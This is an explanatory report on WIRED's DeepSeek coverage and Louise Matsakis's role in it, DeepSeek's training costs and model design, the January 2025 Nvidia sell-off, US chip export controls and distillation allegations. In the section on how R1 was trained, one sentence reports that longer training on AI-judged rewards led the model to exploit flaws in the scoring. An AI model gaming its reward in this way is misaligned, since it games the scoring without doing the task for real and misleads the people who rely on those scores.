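# Louise Matsakis and WIRED's coverage of DeepSeek

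## Who is Louise Matsakis, and what was her part in WIRED's DeepSeek coverage?

Louise Matsakis is a journalist and editor who covers the technology industry, particularly Chinese companies. In November 2024 she joined WIRED, an American technology magazine, as a senior editor on its business desk. Within weeks DeepSeek, a then little-known AI company in Hangzhou, China, began releasing models that came close to the best American ones at a far lower reported cost. Her colleague Zeyi Yang wrote WIRED's main profile of the company. A search for DeepSeek articles from January and February 2025 under Matsakis's byline, alone or shared, turned up none.

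### Her career and her view of the China debate

Matsakis has moved between reporting and editing. Semafor's *Louise Matsakis*, her former staff page at the news start-up, lists earlier jobs at WIRED, NBC News, Vice and Rest of World, which covers technology outside the West. An investigation she co-wrote of the Chinese fast-fashion company Shein won the Society of Publishers in Asia's 2022 award for business reporting. At Semafor she first reported on AI and on China's technology industry, then became deputy news editor. According to the World Economic Forum's *Louise Victoria Matsakis*, she edited breaking news there and helped launch a daily newsletter on Asia with more than 100,000 subscribers.

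Matsakis then freelanced for the Atlantic, NBC News and WIRED. *Matsakis returns to Wired as a senior editor* (Roush, 2024) reproduces the staff note in which Brian Barrett, WIRED's executive editor, announced that she would start on 11 November.

Matsakis had publicly shared her opinions on how Americans talk about China well before DeepSeek. In early 2023 she was the guest on "What the US-China Divide Means for Tech," an episode of Paris Marx's podcast *Tech Won't Save Us*. She had just written about a genre of YouTube videos that predict the collapse of the Chinese economy, sometimes within a stated number of days. She thought most of the creators simply wanted views, but they were also filling a gap in reporting, because China had closed its borders for three years and only a few dozen journalists publishing in English remained in the country.

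She thought the videos reflected an older habit in Western commentary of always describing China as about to take over the world or about to fall apart. She said some analysts call this "Schrödinger's China," and she compared it with American fear of Japan in the 1980s.

In the same conversation, Matsakis objected to technology companies that use China as an argument against regulation, or as a reason to release the most advanced AI tools immediately despite the risks. She often asked people who make this case what winning would look like, and found that they had no good answer. She also asked whether they would give up on the research if the contest ended. She preferred to justify research spending by what it would do for people, such as treating cancer.

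She acknowledged worries about China, including human rights abuses and aggression towards Taiwan, but complained that policies often failed to address the concerns politicians used to justify them. TikTok was her main example. About 19 American states had barred the app from government devices, while the Chinese shopping apps Temu and Shein collected data from millions of Americans with little comment from politicians. Congress had still not passed a national privacy law.

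All of this predates DeepSeek, but it shows what kind of China story Matsakis distrusted when she took the WIRED job.

### DeepSeek up to January 2025

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades using mathematical models and that Liang Wenfeng co-founded in 2015. Liang had studied AI at Zhejiang University. Fortune (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported that he began buying thousands of Nvidia graphics processors in 2021 as a side project, before US export controls began limiting the sale of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Acquaintances thought the purchases were a hobby. One business partner told the Financial Times that Liang talked of building a cluster of 10,000 chips but could not explain why, except to insist that it would change the game.

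High-Flyer announced its move into large AI models in April 2023. Liang said in an interview the next month for 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023) that the models had no direct connection with the fund's trading, so High-Flyer had created a separate company for them.

DeepSeek first drew attention inside China. In May 2024 it released a model, V2, priced at 1 yuan per million tokens (the word fragments that language models process). This was about a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent soon cut their own prices. After DeepSeek released a preview of its R1 model that November, *Deepseek*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, called the company "the Chinese AI lab to watch".

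V3 followed in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. By Monday 27 January, DeepSeek's app ranked first in Apple's American App Store, as Scientific American's *Why DeepSeek's AI Model Just Became the Top-Rated App in the U.S.* reported. That day Nvidia lost $589 billion, or 17% of its market value, which the Reuters Institute's *What DeepSeek may mean for the future of journalism and generative AI* described as the largest one-day loss of any company in history.

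V3 and R1 are open-weight models. A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, or parameters, a very large set of numbers that the developer adjusts during training. OpenAI kept the weights of its leading models private and let customers use the models only through its own service. DeepSeek published its weights, so anyone with enough hardware can download the models, run them privately and modify them, and the company cannot take them back. People often call such models "open source", but outsiders cannot rebuild DeepSeek's models from scratch because the company did not release the training data.

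R1 is also a reasoning model, which means DeepSeek trained it to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. This helps most in mathematics and programming, where later steps depend on earlier ones, but it makes each answer slower and more expensive. DeepSeek built R1 on top of V3, which answers without such a chain. In January, people were surprised that an open-weight model from China had come close to the frontier models, the most capable at the time.

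### Who covered it for WIRED

Yang's profile, WIRED's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI*, appeared on 25 January 2025, five days after R1's release and two days before Nvidia's shares fell. Yang also discussed DeepSeek on ABC News' *What DeepSeek means for the future of AI and its rivals*, broadcast on 27 January, and on *The Chinese AI startup disrupting the tech industry*, from the public radio station KCRW. ABC News introduced Yang as WIRED's senior writer on Chinese technology. A brief search found no interviews in which Matsakis discusses DeepSeek.

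Matsakis's lack of a byline doesn't show whether she worked on the coverage, because editors rarely get one. A desk editor decides with reporters which stories to pursue, assigns them, argues about the angle, presses for better sources and revises the draft, sometimes heavily. Matsakis may have edited much of what WIRED published on DeepSeek that winter, or very little. In the note, Barrett said only that she would work closely with the magazine's US-based reporters, which is too general to tie her to a particular article. She was probably involved to some extent, given her background in Chinese technology, but that is a guess and not grounds for crediting her with Yang's reporting.

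In August 2025, Matsakis and Yang launched Made in China, a WIRED newsletter. She discussed it in an interview with Walt Hickey, who writes the newsletter Numlock News (Hickey (2025), in *Louise Matsakis on Made In China*).

### What Liang had said about the company

Journalists who wanted to explain DeepSeek in January 2025 had few first-hand accounts to use. According to Asia Business Daily's *"Stop Fare Evasion Now," Criticized by China*, DeepSeek's founder, Liang, had given just two media interviews, in 2023 and 2024, both to Waves, an offshoot of the Chinese technology publication 36Kr. ChinaTalk translated the second, from July 2024. Across the two interviews, Liang described his own firm, covering hiring, money, chips and openness.

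He told 36Kr in 2023 that experience matters when hiring for short-term goals but much less in the long run. Burleigh (2025), in *DeepSeek's CEO came out of nowhere to challenge Jensen Huang*, quotes him explaining that experienced people will say at once how to do something, while inexperienced people have to explore and think until they find a solution that fits. In 2024 he described his staff as mostly new graduates of top universities, doctoral students close to finishing, and people who had graduated a few years earlier. Nobody on the V2 team had come back from abroad.

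He also said staff had no fixed roles and could use the company's chips without asking permission. A young researcher came up with the idea for one of V2's main innovations, a redesign of the model's attention mechanism that cut memory use to between 5% and 13% of the usual level. A team then spent months making it work.

Some of this has support from outside the company. The South China Morning Post also described a young research team, after looking at who was credited on the V3 technical report, checking career websites and interviewing former employees. The technical report credits 150 Chinese researchers and engineers, plus 31 people who worked on data automation.

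High-Flyer funded DeepSeek. Liang said in 2024 that he had no plans to raise more money in the short term, that funding had never been the difficulty, and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." DeepSeek did eventually take outside money, $7 billion of it in May 2026. Liang estimated that Chinese developers needed twice the computing power for the same result because their model designs and training methods were weaker, and twice as much again because they used data less efficiently. DeepSeek was trying to close this fourfold gap.

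It is less clear how many chips the company had. It acknowledged having 10,000 of Nvidia's A100s, but ChinaTalk reported a guess by the chip analyst Dylan Patel that it actually had more than 50,000 chips of a newer generation. The difference matters a lot for any story about the company doing more with fewer chips, and Liang's interviews don't settle which number is right.

His case for openness was partly commercial. He argued that keeping a model closed protects a company only until others catch up, as they had with OpenAI. In his view, rivals cannot so easily copy a team that has learned to innovate, and publishing helps attract such a team because researchers take pride in seeing others build on their work. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and said DeepSeek would not abandon it.

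### The complaint about geopolitical framing

In March 2025 the Columbia Journalism Review criticized the wider press, saying that much of its coverage had treated DeepSeek as a move in a contest between two countries. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had framed it similarly when he called DeepSeek's release "AI's Sputnik moment".

Its interviewee was Viola Zhou, who reports on Chinese technology for Rest of World, one of Matsakis's former employers. Zhou had read DeepSeek researchers' posts on X after the release. The researchers were proud, discussed technical problems with people at American companies, and seemed to regard the model as a scientific result to share. Zhou granted that nationalism might play a part, but the people Zhou interviewed in the industry talked more about reputation, business and surviving a saturated home market. Many Chinese founders wanted to get out of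 the technology war, which brings them regulatory trouble on both sides.

Zhou also explained why the cruder version is easy to write. Foreign outlets struggle to get journalists' visas, China does not usually let its own citizens work there as foreign correspondents, and executives avoid English-language media because they expect reporters to frame their comments politically. So reporters do most of their work from abroad, by telephone and on social media. Two years earlier, Matsakis had described much the same lack of reporting from inside China and had the same objection to the coverage that takes its place.

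Liang's interviews only partly support Zhou's view. Liang talks about curiosity and joining a global wave of innovation, and says little about beating anyone. But he repeatedly brings up China's standing. He said the country had been freeriding on other people's inventions for thirty years and that its AI could not remain a follower forever. He also named an American policy as his company's main constraint. A reporter who left out the rivalry would have had trouble explaining why DeepSeek cared so much about efficiency. Zhou describes the mistake of treating rivalry as the motive of everyone involved, which is a fair criticism of the Sputnik comparison. It may not apply to WIRED, since neither the magazine's introduction nor Zhou's answers mentioned WIRED's coverage.

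## What did DeepSeek's models cost, and why did the figure move markets?

The figure that made DeepSeek famous, about $5.6 million, is the company's estimate of what it would cost to rent the chips for V3's final training run. In January 2025 many people took it for the whole cost of building R1. Some investors concluded that AI companies would need far fewer chips than they had planned to buy, and sold Nvidia shares.

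### How DeepSeek arrived at $5.6 million

In its technical report on V3, DeepSeek measured the training in GPU-hours (one AI chip running for one hour). The full run took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, a reduced-performance version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China to comply with export controls. DeepSeek assumed that an H800 rents for $2 an hour, which puts the cost of the run at $5.576 million. On its cluster of 2,048 chips, the run would have lasted about 57 days.

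Outsiders can check whether this is plausible, because the amount of arithmetic in a training run depends mainly on the size of the model and the amount of text. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

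6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Since 2.788 million hours is about 10 billion seconds, each chip must have performed about 330 trillion operations per second. According to *DeepSeek Debates*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, the H800 has the same computing power as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. An H100 can reach about 990 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, and twice that with 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek needed about a third of the 16-bit maximum, which is normal for a well-run training job. The reported hours are enough to train a model of this size, though this doesn't prove that DeepSeek reported them honestly.

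The figure leaves out much of the cost of producing a model. DeepSeek stated in the same report that it excluded earlier research and the experiments it used to choose V3's design, algorithms and data. Because the figure is based on a rental price for chips, it also leaves out salaries and what the company paid for its hardware. If an H800 cost $30,000, roughly what an H100 sold for, the 2,048 chips alone would have cost more than $60 million.

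Executives at two leading AI labs told Reuters that the final training run was only a small part of the total cost, and that working out how to design a run can cost far more than the run itself (Cyprus Mail, *American AI firms try to poke holes in disruptive DeepSeek*, 2025). Gregory Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, also thought the true cost was far above $5.6 million, and compared it with the cost of developing a drug (Michigan Public, 2025). *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, an article in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, objected that the cited numbers were "not yet true", but an added note said this was mostly about the public reaction, because DeepSeek had been explicit about what it left out.

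DeepSeek's own table shows that pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, took 2.664 million of the hours, or 96%. Fine-tuning, which adapts an already trained model, and the other final steps took 5,000 hours. The table therefore rules out one commentator's suggestion, reported by Scientific American, that the cost figure might cover only fine-tuning.

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), by an economist at Italy's central bank, cites Stanford's estimates of about $79 million for GPT-4, $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. These estimates also cover only computing costs, so they are a fairer comparison than a lab's whole budget. But some of the gap comes from the assumed price of chip time. Meta reported using 30.84 million GPU-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, which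 would cost about $62 million at DeepSeek's rate of $2 per GPU-hour. That is about eleven times the cost of V3, rather than thirty.

### How the design saved computation

Nearly all of that elevenfold saving comes from using fewer parameters for each token. Llama 3.1 405B uses all 405 billion of its parameters, while V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion, about an eleventh of Llama's number. Meta and DeepSeek trained these models on similar amounts of text.

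Engineers call this design a mixture of experts. A language model is a stack of layers, and in most of V3's layers DeepSeek replaced one large block of parameters with 256 small networks, called experts, plus one that every token uses. A small part of the model called the router scores the 256 experts for each token. The model runs the token through the eight highest-scoring experts and combines their outputs. It doesn't use the rest of the 256 for that token, though the chips must still hold them in memory.

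This can go wrong if the router keeps choosing the same few experts, because the chips that hold the others then sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use during training, but this can make the model worse. DeepSeek mostly avoided the penalty by adjusting the scores directly, lowering them slightly for overloaded experts and raising them for underused ones.

V3 also saves memory. When a model writes an answer, it draws on every earlier token through a mechanism called attention. To avoid repeating work, it normally stores two lists of numbers, keys and values, for each token, so longer texts take more memory. V3 instead stores a single compressed list for each token and recovers what it needs from that. DeepSeek introduced this design with V2. It helps more with running a model than with training one, because a chip with more free memory can serve more users at once. It is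 especially useful for reasoning models, whose answers can run to thousands of tokens.

The third is 8-bit arithmetic. Developers had typically trained large models with 16-bit numbers. 8-bit numbers take half the memory, and Nvidia's chips can process them about twice as fast, but rounding errors can build up and spoil the training. DeepSeek divided the numbers into small blocks and scaled each block separately, so that one very large value would not make all the others less precise. It also kept the most sensitive calculations at higher precision.

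A mixture of experts is harder to run efficiently than an ordinary model, because the experts sit on different chips and tokens must travel between them. The H800 is weakest at this transfer between chips, so DeepSeek also wrote software that moved data while the chips were calculating. Interconnects estimated that only three to five other labs in the world had done this kind of optimisation well.

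### How DeepSeek turned V3 into R1

DeepSeek made R1 mainly by applying reinforcement learning to V3's base model, the version produced by pre-training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, and the training makes successful attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the process.

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model called R1-Zero, without showing it how to reason. For each question in mathematics, programming or logic, the model wrote 16 answers. A program checked them, for example by comparing the final number with the known solution or by running the code. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* gives a simple account of the scoring, in which a correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0. The model also received a reward for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format.

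The training then compared each answer with the others to the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and all have the right format. Each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. PPO, an older method, needs a second model of similar size to estimate how well an answer is going. DeepSeek's method uses the group average instead, which saves memory and computation.

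During this training, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers to each problem. The model's answers also grew longer, and it rechecked its own steps more often. These results are the best evidence that the training method worked, although the method depends on problems whose answers a program can check.

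R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then ran reinforcement learning with an added reward for staying in one language. DeepSeek used the resulting model to help produce about 800,000 examples, including writing and other general tasks, and fine-tuned on those. A last round of reinforcement learning added rewards for being helpful and harmless.

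These last rewards came from other AI models, since no simple program can judge whether an essay is helpful. DeepSeek used them only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps, because training longer with them led the model to exploit flaws in the scoring.

The cost of training R1-Zero and R1 became public in September 2025, in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the version of the paper published in Nature. Training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 H800 GPUs, and training R1 took about 80 hours on the same chips. Preparing training examples took another 5,000 GPU-hours, bringing the total to about 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at $2 per GPU-hour.

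| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3 pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3 extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3 post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Preparing examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |

heise online's *Deepseek-R1* reported that training R1 "cost just $294,000", significantly less than previous estimates. But the new figure does not replace the old one. It covers only the extra training, and R1 could not exist without V3's base model, so the two together come to about $5.9 million. The $294,000 also leaves out earlier experiments on a smaller model, which DeepSeek ran on A100s, an older Nvidia chip.

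The low cost of this step still matters to anyone who already has a good base model. Lewis Tunstall, a machine-learning engineer at Hugging Face, told Gibney (*Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, 2025) that other researchers were applying the methods to existing models and trying to extend them beyond mathematics and programming.

### What WIRED reported, and how many chips DeepSeek had

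Will Knight, who covers AI for WIRED, wrote the magazine's article on the American reaction, *DeepSeek's New AI Model Sparks Shock, Awe, and Questions From US Competitors*. It had appeared by 28 January, when OAIMA, a trade association, reproduced its opening in a news item, *DeepSeek's New AI Model Gets People Talking* (2025). Knight called the budget "seemingly" tiny and treated the $5.6 million figure with caution. Umesh Padval, an investor at Thomvest Ventures, told him that the result would be impressive "even if it's $60 million".

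Padval's point holds up fairly well. Ten times the reported figure would still be less than Stanford's estimate for GPT-4's training run alone.

Knight mainly argued that AI companies were moving from ever-larger models towards abilities such as reasoning, which gave smaller companies an opening. Ali Ghodsi, chief executive of the data company Databricks, expected the shift to let many more organisations take part. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI developer Cohere, thought the next advances would come from efficiency rather than unlimited computing power. Both had commercial reasons to like this view. Databricks helps customers build their own models, and Cohere, in which Thomvest had invested, competes with much richer labs.

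Knight also reported that DeepSeek acknowledged having 10,000 A100s, and that an anonymous source at another AI company guessed it had used about 50,000 Nvidia chips. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s that it could not talk about. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) lists Wang's claim among its references.

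SemiAnalysis, whose founder Dylan Patel had made the earlier guess reported by ChinaTalk, gave a more careful estimate of around 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. It rejected the claim that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. It also said that DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, which used them for trading as well. These estimates may not be independent, and none comes with proof.

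The V3 figure could still be accurate if DeepSeek had a large stock of chips, since the final run needed only 2,048 of them. But DeepSeek would then have had far more money and equipment than $5.6 million suggests. The 20,000 H800s and H100s in SemiAnalysis's estimate would have cost about $600 million at $30,000 each.

### Why Nvidia lost $589 billion

The V3 figure had been public for about a month before the market fell on Monday 27 January. DeepSeek had since released R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and science and was much cheaper to use. Taboga lists DeepSeek's price as $2.19 per million tokens of output, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview. Share prices fell only after a week of people trying the model and analysts writing about it.

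Nvidia's 17% fall was part of a wider drop in chip shares. Between Friday's close and Monday's, an index of semiconductor companies fell 9.1%, while the S&P 500 lost 1.5%. Meta, a large buyer of AI chips, rose 1.9%. These moves are roughly what one would expect if investors thought AI had become cheaper to make, which is bad for companies that sell the equipment and may be good for those that buy it.

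Investors had priced Nvidia's shares on the expectation that AI companies would keep buying enormous numbers of its most expensive chips. DeepSeek appeared to have matched a leading model with a small fraction of the usual computing power. Investors reasoned roughly that if other AI companies could copy its methods, those companies would need fewer chips for each model and Nvidia would sell less. *What is China's DeepSeek*, a Bloomberg article by Rai and Purnell (2025), made a similar point in a caption, which said that DeepSeek's efficiency called into question the need for vast spending on chips. KRDO, a Colorado television station, carried a report that analysts expected the big technology companies to scale back their data-centre plans.

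A later episode supports this explanation. In July 2026 another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3, which was also close to the frontier but cost about as much to use as other leading models. The S&P 500 again fell 1.5%, but Nvidia fell only 4.6%. Rival Chinese developers lost the most, with Zhipu AI falling 35.1%. So a strong Chinese model was not enough to hurt chipmakers as much as in January 2025, when investors also thought AI had become much cheaper. Taboga warns that these movements don't prove cause, because companies reported results in both periods, and the United States and Iran were also fighting in July 2026.

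### Did cheaper AI reduce the demand for chips?

Many people in AI thought investors had drawn the wrong conclusion. Fortune reported the view in Silicon Valley that cheap AI would be used more widely and would still need powerful chips to run. Zvi Mowshowitz collected similar replies in *DeepSeek Lemon, It's Wednesday*. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, argued there that better algorithms and more computing power complement each other, since better algorithms get more out of the same amount of computing. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, suggested applying DeepSeek's techniques with ten times the computing power.

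GBH's *What is DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company upending the stock market* (2025) reported that Nvidia responded similarly, calling R1 "an excellent AI advancement" and a perfect example of test-time scaling, which means improving answers by using more computation while the model is running. Nvidia and OpenAI both had an interest in persuading investors that the world still needed more chips, but the technical point was sound because R1, though cheap to train, wrote far more tokens per answer than V3.

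The disagreement was about how much more AI people would use once it became cheaper. If the computing needed for a task falls by nine-tenths and people do five times as many tasks, total demand for computing halves, but if they do twenty times as many, it doubles. Economists call the second outcome the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal.

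Spending since then has gone as critics of the sell-off expected. When Nvidia's shares fell, analysts expected the big American cloud companies to spend $250 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, according to the Reuters story. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta reported roughly $400 billion in total capital spending that year, which includes more than AI infrastructure, though much of it went on data centres. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 to $82 billion a year later.

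According to Taboga's figures, weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers use many companies' models, grew about a hundredfold in 18 months, from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. Nvidia's revenue did not quite double in a year. This difference fits the idea that each token became much cheaper to produce and people used far more of them. However, OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market, and some of the increase comes from its own growth as a company.

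Taboga calls this the Jevons paradox in practice. That is probably right, but the figures cannot show how much of the growth came from lower costs. Over the same period, models became more capable and companies began using them as agents for long tasks, which takes many more tokens. The prediction that the big technology companies would cut back was wrong, but demand for chips might have grown nearly as fast without DeepSeek.

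## Did DeepSeek show that the United States was losing its lead in AI?

DeepSeek's releases showed that the American lead was smaller than many people in Washington and Silicon Valley had assumed, but not that it was gone. As of December 2026, the best public American models were still ahead of the best open-weight Chinese model, by about three months on one measure.

Before DeepSeek, many people expected American labs to stay well ahead because they could spend far more than their Chinese rivals and export controls kept the best chips out of China. In *DeepSeek Prompts a Rethink*, Hendrix (2025) wrote that DeepSeek's results, if they held up, could call into question both the big American companies' strategy and the US government's policy.

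### Why the United States restricted chips

The Biden administration issued its main controls on 7 October 2022. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* describes them as a break with decades of mostly market-driven policy. The government now wanted to keep control of "chokepoints", such as the design of AI chips, where Chinese companies depended on American technology.

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Biden's officials thought neither country could defeat the other without catastrophic consequences, so they aimed to preserve American advantages while avoiding war. Technology was central to that plan, and the administration wanted to keep "as large a lead as possible", a phrase quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Trump's U-Turn on Nvidia Spurs Talk of Grand Bargain With China* (2025).

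Some people in the national security debate also believed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was close. Programmable Mutter, a newsletter on technology and politics, explains why this made even a short lead seem valuable. If strong AI helps its owners build stronger AI, a country with a lead of a year or two might stay ahead for good. Without that feedback, a lead of a few months is worth much less.

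The rules also left gaps. Nvidia could sell the H800 to China until October 2023, and afterwards it sold the H20, which it designed to fit the tighter limits.

### What people concluded in early 2025

The argument that the United States had lost its lead rested on test results. SemiAnalysis combined scores from four benchmarks into one number, with the best result on each test in each period counted as 100. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 in its period, when Meta's open-weight Llama 2 70B scored 39.9. In December 2024, DeepSeek's V3 scored 94.1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 95.5. DeepSeek's R1 then roughly matched OpenAI's o1 about four months after the o1 preview was released.

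But these were not the newest American models. GPT-4o was seven months old when V3 came out, and OpenAI had already announced o3, the successor to o1. A fair comparison also has to account for when American labs reached the same level.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, compared DeepSeek's V3 with his company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 9 to 12 months before he wrote the essay in January 2025, and DeepSeek had trained V3 in November and December 2024. Because Sonnet was still better on many tests, he concluded that DeepSeek had come close to American models 7 to 10 months older, at a much lower cost.

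Amodei also argued that V3's low cost was normal. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of ability fell about fourfold a year, and he allowed another factor of two because V3 was weaker than the American models. A model like V3 should then cost about an eighth as much as an American model from a year earlier. Eight times V3's $5.6 million is about $45 million, which is roughly consistent with Amodei's figure of "a few $10M's" for training Sonnet.

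The fourfold rate is his own guess, and his company competes with DeepSeek. Still, unlike most commentators, he knew firsthand what a leading American model cost. He also credited DeepSeek with real engineering advances and thought it significant that a Chinese company was the first to show the expected savings.

On R1, he thought several companies could briefly produce good reasoning models because this kind of reinforcement learning was new and still cheap. He expected that to end once labs were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on it.

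### Had the export controls failed?

Defenders of the export controls argued that they had not yet had time to work. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800 chips, which Nvidia had probably shipped while it was still legal to do so. Amodei added that the controls were never meant to stop a Chinese company from getting a few tens of thousands of chips. He expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans would take millions of chips and would probably happen in 2026 or 2027. He thought smugglers might hide $1 billion of trade but could hardly hide $100 billion.

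This defence is reasonable, but it makes the policy hard to judge. Amodei thought the reports that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips were plausible, and guessed that this was within a factor of two or three of what the major American companies had. If so, the controls had not held DeepSeek back very much by January 2025, and the case for them depended on what would happen later.

Others thought the controls had backfired by forcing DeepSeek to be efficient. Some direct evidence supports this, since DeepSeek wrote special software to work around the H800's slow communication between chips. Liang had also called the chip bans his company's main difficulty. Rhodium Group, a research firm, argued more broadly that the controls "turbocharged" China's drive for technological self-reliance.

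Amodei disagreed, saying the controls were not the main reason DeepSeek innovated. He is probably right about much of V3's design, because using a mixture of experts and less memory for attention saves money whatever chips a company has. The communication software is a better example of an innovation the controls caused.

Efficiency also doesn't cancel the disadvantage of having weaker chips. Alan Estevez, who ran the export controls under Biden, told The Wire China that Chinese companies have to connect weaker chips in more complicated ways, with worse software and higher power bills. American labs could also apply DeepSeek's published methods on more and better chips.

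The evidence from early 2025 best fits the view that the United States had a real but short lead in AI. That view is compatible with export controls having taken effect slowly and encouraged some useful engineering in the meantime.

### Why distillation matters

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, saves the answers and fine-tunes its own model on them. This can be much cheaper than discovering how to produce such answers.

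If DeepSeek had relied on distillation, R1 would be weaker evidence that the company could overtake American labs, because distillation requires someone else to build the better model first. The American lead would also be less valuable, since rivals could copy some of the results of expensive research within months.

In January 2025 OpenAI told the Financial Times it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. OpenAI's terms forbid using those outputs to train competing models. Amodei took no position on the reports in his essay. DeepSeek later told the reviewers of its Nature paper that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that some of the web pages used to train V3's base model contained AI-generated text.

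In February 2026, OpenAI repeated its complaint to a congressional committee, and Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of those exchanges to DeepSeek. That is tiny compared with the trillions of tokens used in pre-training, but not trivial for fine-tuning, since DeepSeek had fine-tuned R1 on about 800,000 examples.

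The distillation allegations don't fully explain R1's performance, because R1-Zero's gains in mathematics came from reinforcement learning. Distillation may have helped Chinese companies keep up, but nobody outside those companies can say how many months they gained from it.

### Why Trump reversed course on the H20

R1 made the H20 more important. According to Amodei, the chip is less efficient for training models but more efficient for running them, and reasoning models need a lot of computation to run. He thought the United States should ban the H20.

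The Trump administration changed its mind about H20 sales several times. Feng and Allyn (2025) reported that the White House put planned limits on hold in April 2025, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago. The government blocked the sales later that month anyway. In July it told Nvidia that sales could soon resume, and in August it agreed to take 15% of the revenue from them.

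Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the administration wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, as Bloomberg Law reported. The idea was that companies building on Nvidia's chips are less likely to help create a Chinese alternative.

There were other likely reasons. Analysts who spoke to Fortune (2025) saw the deal as a one-off result of trade negotiations with China. The Wire China (2025) emphasised Huang's ability to bypass officials and deal directly with Trump. A former official who had worked for both Trump and Biden told the magazine that "export controls aren't in vogue".

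A serious weakness in Lutnick's argument is that the Chinese government was trying to end its dependence on American technology. For this reason, Rhodium Group doubted that the plan would work. Estevez said the Biden administration had considered the same argument and rejected it, because he thought China usually learned a technology, undercut the market and then owned it.

WIRED's Made in China newsletter discussed the reversal in August 2025. It contrasted two views of how the United States could stay ahead. Amodei wanted to deny China computing power, while David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, wanted to gain customers by having the rest of the world build on American technology.

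Whoever wrote the edition mentions working closely with Graham Webster, a China specialist at Stanford, on his history of the Biden chip controls for WIRED. Matsakis probably wrote it, because editing an outside writer fits her job better than Yang's.

WIRED covered Nvidia's lobbying again in January 2026. *Nvidia's Campaign to Sell AI Chips to China Finally Pays Off* (2026), a notice about the article from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes the article's subject as the reversal of the controls and renewed sales of advanced chips. CSET analyst Sam Bresnick contributed to the article. The notice doesn't name the article's author, so it gives no reason to credit Matsakis.

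### How large was the gap in 2026?

Researchers usually measure the gap by how long ago a closed model, one whose weights its developer keeps private, first reached the best open-weight model's current score. This isn't quite a comparison of China with the United States, but the best open-weight models of 2026 were Chinese.

The answer depends on which tests are used. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of roughly 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public questions, sometimes by accident, so the gap on private tests is probably closer to the real difference in ability. The analysis also found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025, so anyone who predicted Chinese leadership by extrapolating from that month was starting from an unusually favorable point.

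Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average gap for 2026 at four months on its combined index. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* estimated that open models had always been 6 to 18 months behind.

Moonshot AI reopened the debate in July 2026 with Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as V3. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) quotes analysts who thought it could narrow the gap further. Yang wrote about it in a WIRED column that month.

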